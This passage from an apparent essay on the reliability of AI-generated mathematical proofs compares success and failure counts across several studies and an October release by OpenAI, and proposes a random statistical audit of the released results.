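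It therefore makes sense to require formal proofs of AI-generated results where the necessary formal definitions exist, but also to require a written explanation. The author should put the main statements in a short separate file, use an independently written statement if there is one, and report any differences between the formal and written proofs. Where the definitions don't exist yet, requiring formal proofs would exclude correct proofs along with false ones, and expert reading is the better check.

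## Counting successes and failures on problems nobody has solved

A careful referee or a formal check in Lean can settle whether an AI system's claimed proof is correct. A mathematician also has to know how many of the system's other claims failed before deciding how far to trust the next one, and companies rarely publish that number.

Suppose two companies each announce 10 solved problems. The first company's system tried 20 problems and claimed 10 proofs, all correct. The second company's system tried 4,000 problems and claimed 500 proofs, and experts at the company spent months finding the 10 correct ones. The first system has a precision of 100% and the second 2%, but checking the announced proofs wouldn't reveal the difference, because all 20 are correct.

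Adamczewski and Bloom take this complaint about selective reporting from a 2026 lecture by Tao. Tao also objected that companies often don't disclose how many attempts they made or what they spent, that outsiders can't tell how much mathematicians steered the system, and that part of a solution may already be in the literature.

### Four numbers

A reliability record for open problems needs four numbers: the problems attempted (N), the claims made (C), the claims checked (M) and the claims upheld (K). First Proof's referees read every submission, so M equalled C. On open problems M is often much smaller, and the unchecked claims could all be right or all be wrong. Precision then lies somewhere between

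K / C and (K + C − M) / C.

If a system makes 100 claims and checkers uphold 18 of the 20 they examine, the share of all 100 that are correct could be anywhere from 18% to 98%, depending on the 80 unchecked claims. If the checkers chose the 20 at random, the 95% Wilson interval narrows the range to about 70–97%. If they chose the 20 that looked most convincing, they have learned little about the other 80.

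### Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems

Google DeepMind has published all four numbers for Aletheia. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, describe a run from 2 to 9 December 2025 on the 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's website then listed as open. Aletheia's own checker kept 212 answers as potentially correct, a coverage of 30%. Twelve of these were too ambiguous to grade, in some cases because the question itself was open-ended. Mathematicians graded the other 200:

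| Standard | Answers that meet it | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Technically correct | 63 | 31.5% |
| Also answers the question as meant | 13 | 6.5% |
| Also appears to be new | 5 | 2.5% |

The remaining 137 answers were fundamentally flawed. Someone who wanted solutions to the intended problems would have had to read about 15 answers to find each useful one, even after Aletheia had discarded more than two-thirds of its output.

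The drop from 63 to 13 comes entirely from misread statements. Fifty answers were valid proofs of something Erdős hadn't meant to ask, and the misreading often made the problem trivial. Most of the misreadings involved conventions for technical terms, which Bloom's site explains. Feng and colleagues hadn't given Aletheia those explanations, so it often chose a different standard meaning. In other cases the site or Erdős had left out a condition. For Problem 75, the site accurately copied the wording from one of Erdős's papers, but external experts pointed out that this wording was flawed.

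The testers therefore caused some of those 50 failures, and a better prompt would probably have raised the 6.5%. But a mathematician entering her own conjecture can just as easily forget to state a convention, so the lower figure may be closer to what she would experience.

The count drops from 13 to five because eight of the problems already had solutions in the literature. For five of the eight, Aletheia found the published solution. For the other three, it produced a correct solution by itself, and the team later found an earlier one. One of those three, problem 1089, was answered in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seem not to have known that they were answering Erdős. Another, problem 397, is a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test. Feng and colleagues searched Aletheia's logs to check that it hadn't copied these solutions, but they couldn't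 rule out that the model had absorbed them in training.

Even the count of five is generous, because it includes three problems on which Aletheia answered only one of several questions. The team's experts thought none of the five would merit a research paper. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) credits Aletheia with four.

The counts also fell in the weeks before DeepMind announced its results, as people examined the solutions more closely. At one stage the team had nine new solutions rather than the final five, and substantially more than the final 13 that seemed to answer the intended question. Searching the literature and working out what each problem meant took longer than checking the proofs.

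Most of the mathematicians who did the first round of grading were not specialists in the relevant areas and worked quickly, so they may have rejected some correct answers. Nobody graded the 488 answers that Aletheia's checker had rejected. Jiang and colleagues warn against quoting 13 out of 700 as a success rate, because the 13 mix new solutions with old ones and some of the 700 problems weren't really open.

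Feng and colleagues say they emphasised these figures on Tao's advice. They point out that people who argue that AI speeds up mathematics usually present only the successes and leave out the hours spent reading wrong proofs and searching for earlier solutions. The percentages describe a system from 2025 and are surely out of date, but few later announcements have included figures as complete.

### ProofCouncil on researchers' own problems

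Aletheia's graders had to guess what Erdős meant. Schmitt and colleagues could ask. They invited every member of ETH Zurich's mathematics department to send in open problems, and collected 30, including a few from other institutions. With three Erdős problems added, ProofCouncil attempted 33 in all, at a recorded cost of about $213 each. The team sent its outputs on the 30 collected problems back to the people who had posed them, and received 21 reviews:

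| Verdict of the person who posed the problem | Outputs |
|---|---|
| Complete solution | 5 |
| Promising, but not yet fully verified | 2 |
| Useful partial progress | 8 |
| No apparent errors, but little progress | 4 |
| Correct solution to an easier problem than intended | 2 |

No reviewer reported that a claimed solution was mathematically wrong. If the first two rows and the last are the claimed proofs, and the other 12 outputs were openly presented as incomplete, ProofCouncil produced nine claimed proofs. Of these, seven to nine are technically correct, and five to seven (56–78%) solve the problem as intended.

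That is a much better record than Aletheia's, but the sample is tiny. ProofCouncil's precision in First Proof's June batch was 75%, and a system with that precision would make nine correct claims in a row about 8% of the time. The reviewers also probably searched for faults less thoroughly than First Proof's referees.

Nine researchers' verdicts are missing, and those verdicts may not resemble the other 21. A researcher might not bother to reply about a useless output, or might still be working through a promising one. Depending on those nine verdicts and the two unverified proofs, ProofCouncil solved between 17% and 53% of the 30 problems.

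The runs also weren't a clean test of one system. Schmitt and colleagues used the feedback to improve ProofCouncil as they went, three problems in the first large run hit execution errors, and the last run allowed up to 200 rounds of revision instead of ten. A team member contributed one of the problems and gave the solution to three outside experts, who judged the results new and the argument likely correct.

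Two of the nine claims rested on a misreading of the problem, compared with 50 of Aletheia's 63 correct answers. The share was probably lower because the team had GPT-5.5 Pro screen every problem for missing information, then agreed any changes with the person who had submitted it. The two studies used different systems and different problems, so comparing them can't show how much these checks helped.

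### Conjectures drawn at random

Erdős's questions and the problems that researchers choose to send in are both unusual samples of open problems. Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, tried to find out how AI systems do on ordinary conjectures. They collected conjectures from recent mathematics papers and used two language models to remove those that weren't open, which left 1,924. Then they drew 200 papers at random and one conjecture from each, so that papers with many conjectures didn't count more than papers with one.

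Three OpenAI models tried the conjectures in turn. Each later model received only what the previous ones had left unresolved, along with their notes.

| Model | Attempted | Counterexamples | Proofs | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 49 | 33 | 118 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 15 | 11 | 92 |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 6 | 11 | 75 |

The models claimed to resolve 125 of the 200 conjectures, a coverage of 62.5%, but they also often gave up. GPT-5.6 Sol left 59% unresolved under a prompt stating that a claim with a gap was "far worse" than an honest admission of failure. The models still left about 80% of the problems they received unresolved when later prompts pushed harder for a complete answer.

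No expert has graded the 125 claims, so nobody knows what share is correct. A new session of the same model reviewed each claim and passed 84%, but that figure is compatible with very different levels of precision. If the reviewing model accepts 95% of correct claims and 50% of false ones, an 84% pass rate means that about 76% of the claims are correct. If it still accepts 95% of correct claims but 80% of false ones, about 27% are correct. Jenne and colleagues warn against treating their figures as rates of newly solved problems.

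All 17 of Astra's claims passed review, although Astra was given only the conjectures that two other models had failed to resolve. Astra may be more reliable than those models. It may also judge its own work more leniently, and this design can't distinguish between these explanations.

Many of the successes would be disappointing even if all were correct. The reviewing model classed about 60% of the accepted counterexamples from the first two rounds as standard examples that any specialist would try. One was a graph with a single vertex, and another was the trivial group, which has only one element. The mathematicians who posed those conjectures probably meant to exclude such cases. Nine of the accepted proofs concerned conjectures that a newer paper, by the same mathematicians or by others, had since settled.

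The random draw is still valuable because it fixes the denominator in advance, so nobody can adjust it to make a model look better. If specialists graded even 30 of the 125 claims, also drawn at random, the study would yield an estimate of precision on ordinary conjectures.

### FrontierMath Erdős and its failed attempts

After GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems in the benchmark run of FrontierMath Erdős, Adamczewski and Bloom kept going with the same model, using larger budgets and different settings, and published the failures along with the successes:

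| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47–271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154–249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Of the other 63 problems, 56 received between two and five completed attempts each. All 172 of those attempts failed. The full set of attempts cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five problems solved. The benchmark run had cost about $10,000 per problem solved.

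The five solutions would have been impressive if announced alone. Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and he called it perhaps his first serious problem. It asks how small the largest member of a set of n whole numbers can be if no two different subsets have the same sum. The powers of two, 1, 2, 4 and so on, have this property, and Erdős conjectured that no other such set could have a largest member smaller than theirs by more than a constant factor. Astra disproved this. Readers who saw only that result and its cost of a few hundred dollars might conclude that such problems had become cheap to solve.

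The table also shows that the chance of success varies widely between problems. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time and never solved most of the others. If every problem had the 3% chance implied by the benchmark score, six successes out of six on problem 74 would be practically impossible. Repeating the attempts therefore adds fewer new solutions than it would if every attempt independently had the same chance of success.

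Adamczewski and Bloom were also strict about their $300 spending limit. Astra first solved problem 1 during the benchmark run, but the team had been calculating its spending at another model's lower prices. At Astra's actual prices, the solution cost $405, so they left it out of the score.

This test measures Astra's yield very well, but because Lean rejects invalid proofs, it provides almost no evidence of how often Astra would make a false claim in prose.

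### OpenAI's October release

OpenAI's 6 October 2026 release was much larger than any of these studies. It contained 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 results, and OpenAI disclosed that its unreleased model had attempted about 4,000 problems. This disclosure was a great improvement on August, when, as Willison noted, OpenAI gave no such figure for its ten results.

The 372 results amount to 9.3% of the problems attempted. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of these results and solutions to special cases for another 27%. The claimed full solutions therefore number about 234, or about 6% of the problems attempted. Leech and colleagues contrast the 9.3% with a 45% rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement. It is hard to interpret either rate without knowing how OpenAI chose the problems.

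An OpenAI representative told Retraction Watch that about half the results were released without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues found that 42% of the 372 problems, or about 156, had a complete Lean proof. The earlier count of 127 may be lower because OpenAI has kept adding formal proofs, or because the two counts used different criteria. Leech and colleagues also wrote that, as of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

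With these figures, OpenAI's release can stand next to the other tests:

| Test | Attempted | Claims made | Claims checked | Claims upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia | 700 | 212 | 200 | 63, of which 13 as meant |
| ProofCouncil, reviewed problems only | 21 | 9 | 9, two of them incompletely | 5 to 7 as meant |
| Random conjectures | 200 | 125 | None by experts | Unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra on Erdős problems | 68 | 2 | 2, by Lean | 2 |
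| OpenAI's October release | About 4,000 | 372 | About 156, by Lean | About 156, if the statements are faithful |

The 372 may also not include every proof the model claimed. OpenAI could have discarded others before publishing, and the totals alone don't show whether it did. As with the company's First Proof entry in February, the release may therefore reflect the reliability of the whole process and not of the model alone.

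### What three withdrawals can tell us

On 7 October, a day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two relied on a construction from it. One of the three concerned Weil classes, which are objects in algebraic geometry. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the changes, which ranged from repaired proofs and corrected claims to a single outdated citation. OpenAI says it found these problems in an internal audit.

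Three withdrawals out of 722 is 0.4%, but the true error rate could be higher because this figure counts only the errors that somebody had found. If the people checking had found a share d of all the fatally flawed papers, the true number of such papers is 3/d, which is six if they had found half and sixty if they had found one in twenty.

OpenAI could have narrowed this range by publishing how many papers its audit covered. Three fatal errors would be alarming in 30 papers but excellent in 700, and the correction log would look the same in either case. Later withdrawals will have the same weakness, because mathematicians will study the famous results closely, but an error in an obscure paper may survive for years because no one needs the result.

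The number of withdrawals can also overstate the number of separate mistakes, since one sign error caused all three. Other errors could also lead to several withdrawals each. According to Leech and colleagues, the manuscript on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, one of the most important in the release, depends on two other new results in it that nobody had yet confirmed.

The repairs are harder to classify. Under First Proof's June rules, a paper that needed a clearer hypothesis would pass with minor revisions, but one with a serious gap in its proof would not, even if its author later filled the gap. Counting all 17 changed manuscripts as errors gives an error rate of 2.4%. That count is too strict because it includes an outdated citation, and it still covers only the errors that were found.

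Experts' first reactions don't supply the missing rate either. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and, Infobae reports, found seven relevant and only one formally verified. He was judging interest, not correctness, so his count doesn't mean the other 23 were wrong. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, wasn't surprised that an error had spread between papers. He thought OpenAI should have released the results with Lean proofs first, which would have delayed the less reliable half until someone could check it.

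24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* relays an account by the mathematician Melissa Lee. A senior colleague of hers tried to read one paper on a problem he cared about and found it so unclear that he would have rejected it at once as a referee. Lee also gave one of the prominent results to GPT-5.6 Sol, which called it a serious hallucination. This is weak evidence, since a weaker model may reject a correct proof it can't follow.

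### The Navier–Stokes claim and other late results

OpenAI's most famous claims have followed a different course, in which the theorem gained acceptance before the written proof did.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that an internal system had shown that the equations of fluid motion can develop a singularity in finite time, meaning that an initially smooth flow can break down. The company published a written proof and a Lean proof together. The same day, Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treated the problem as solved but noted that the result was controversial.

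A month later, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the argument in the paper. According to Hindustan Times, Hansen doubts that the mismatch is fatal and thinks that the Lean code accurately reflects a solution. OpenAI says that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. As with the proof that Aristotle repaired, the Lean code supports the theorem but not the written argument. A count of upheld claims would list the theorem and the paper separately, with the paper still marked as unchecked.

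Tao's concern about human guidance also applies here. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas, which OpenAI denied. They also estimated its computing costs at around $15 million, according to 24tv.ua.

OpenAI's claim of 26 October about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, reached a similar state. It covers only the first half of another Millennium Prize problem, that the theory exists in a rigorous sense. OpenAI asked five outside physicists to assess the claim, and on 10 November they said they were satisfied. They had checked that the formal statement matched the problem, as Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* explains, and they published about a million lines of Lean. They had not published the 1,147-page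 written proof, which they said they did not claim to fully understand.

Another AI-assisted claim about the Navier–Stokes equations came on 20 November, the same day as Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody outside the team had checked the Navier–Stokes claim when the Hindustan Times published *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

These results received attention because they were famous, and their record can't represent the rest of OpenAI's output. AGMAI, a panel of mathematicians, has asked AI companies to publish how they select their problems. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that the panel also advised against giving chosen individuals early access, partly because the selection could be biased.

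### A random audit

Mathematicians would learn more about the October release from a fairly small audit than from a long list of corrections. Complete Lean proofs cover 42% of the 372 results, so the audit would naturally focus on the remaining 216 or so. The auditors would draw some of these at random and have specialists referee each one thoroughly.

Suppose they draw n results and uphold them all. Let e be the true share of false claims. The chance of drawing n correct ones in a row is about

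(1 − e)ⁿ.

If e were so large that this chance fell below 5%, a clean audit would be a surprising piece of luck. The 95% upper limit on e is therefore the value at which (1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − e) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small e, ln(1 − e) is close to −e, so

e ≈ 3 / n.

| Results audited, all upheld | Upper limit from 3/n | More exact upper limit |
|---|---|---|
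| 10 | 30% | 25.9% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 60 | 5% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3% | 3.0% |

If an audit of 30 results found none false, it would show with 95% confidence that less than about 10% of the 216, or roughly 21, are false. The exact limit is slightly lower, at 19, because the 30 results are a good part of the collection. At First Proof's rate, the audit would take about 45 person-days. Longer papers would raise that figure, but the audit would still take only about a seventh of the work of reading all 216.

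An audit that found mistakes would be just as useful. If three of the 30 claims were false, the Wilson interval would run from about 3.5% to 26%, or between 7 and 55 false results among the 216. Mathematicians would then know to check any of these papers before building on it, and OpenAI would have a reason to finish the formal proofs first.

The thirty papers have to be drawn at random, because the 3/n rule would not apply to papers that specialists chose because they looked interesting, as Buzzard's were. The auditors should also work from the version of 6 October. Otherwise OpenAI could repair a paper between the draw and the verdict, and the audit would measure the repaired collection. They also need to decide beforehand whether a correct proof of a misread problem counts as upheld. Excluding such proofs lowered the precision of Aletheia's answers from 31.5% to 6.5%.

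When several sampled papers depend on the same lemma, they can all fail if the lemma is wrong, so the sample contains less information than its size suggests. The auditors could reduce this problem by tracing the dependencies first and sampling from groups of connected papers.

Referees also miss errors. If they catch a fatal error with probability d, the upper limit on the rate of fatal errors rises to about 3/(nd). At d = 80%, if an audit of 30 results finds no fatal errors, the limit is 12.5% instead of 10%.

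The 156 or so results with Lean proofs need a separate audit that takes less work, in which specialists compare a random sample of the formal statements with the original problems. The few results that many others will use all need a full check, because a random sample of 30 papers out of 216 has an 86% chance of missing any particular one.

A sample of this size cannot establish a very low error rate. To show that no more than two of the 216 results are false, the auditors would have to read 136 of them and find no errors.
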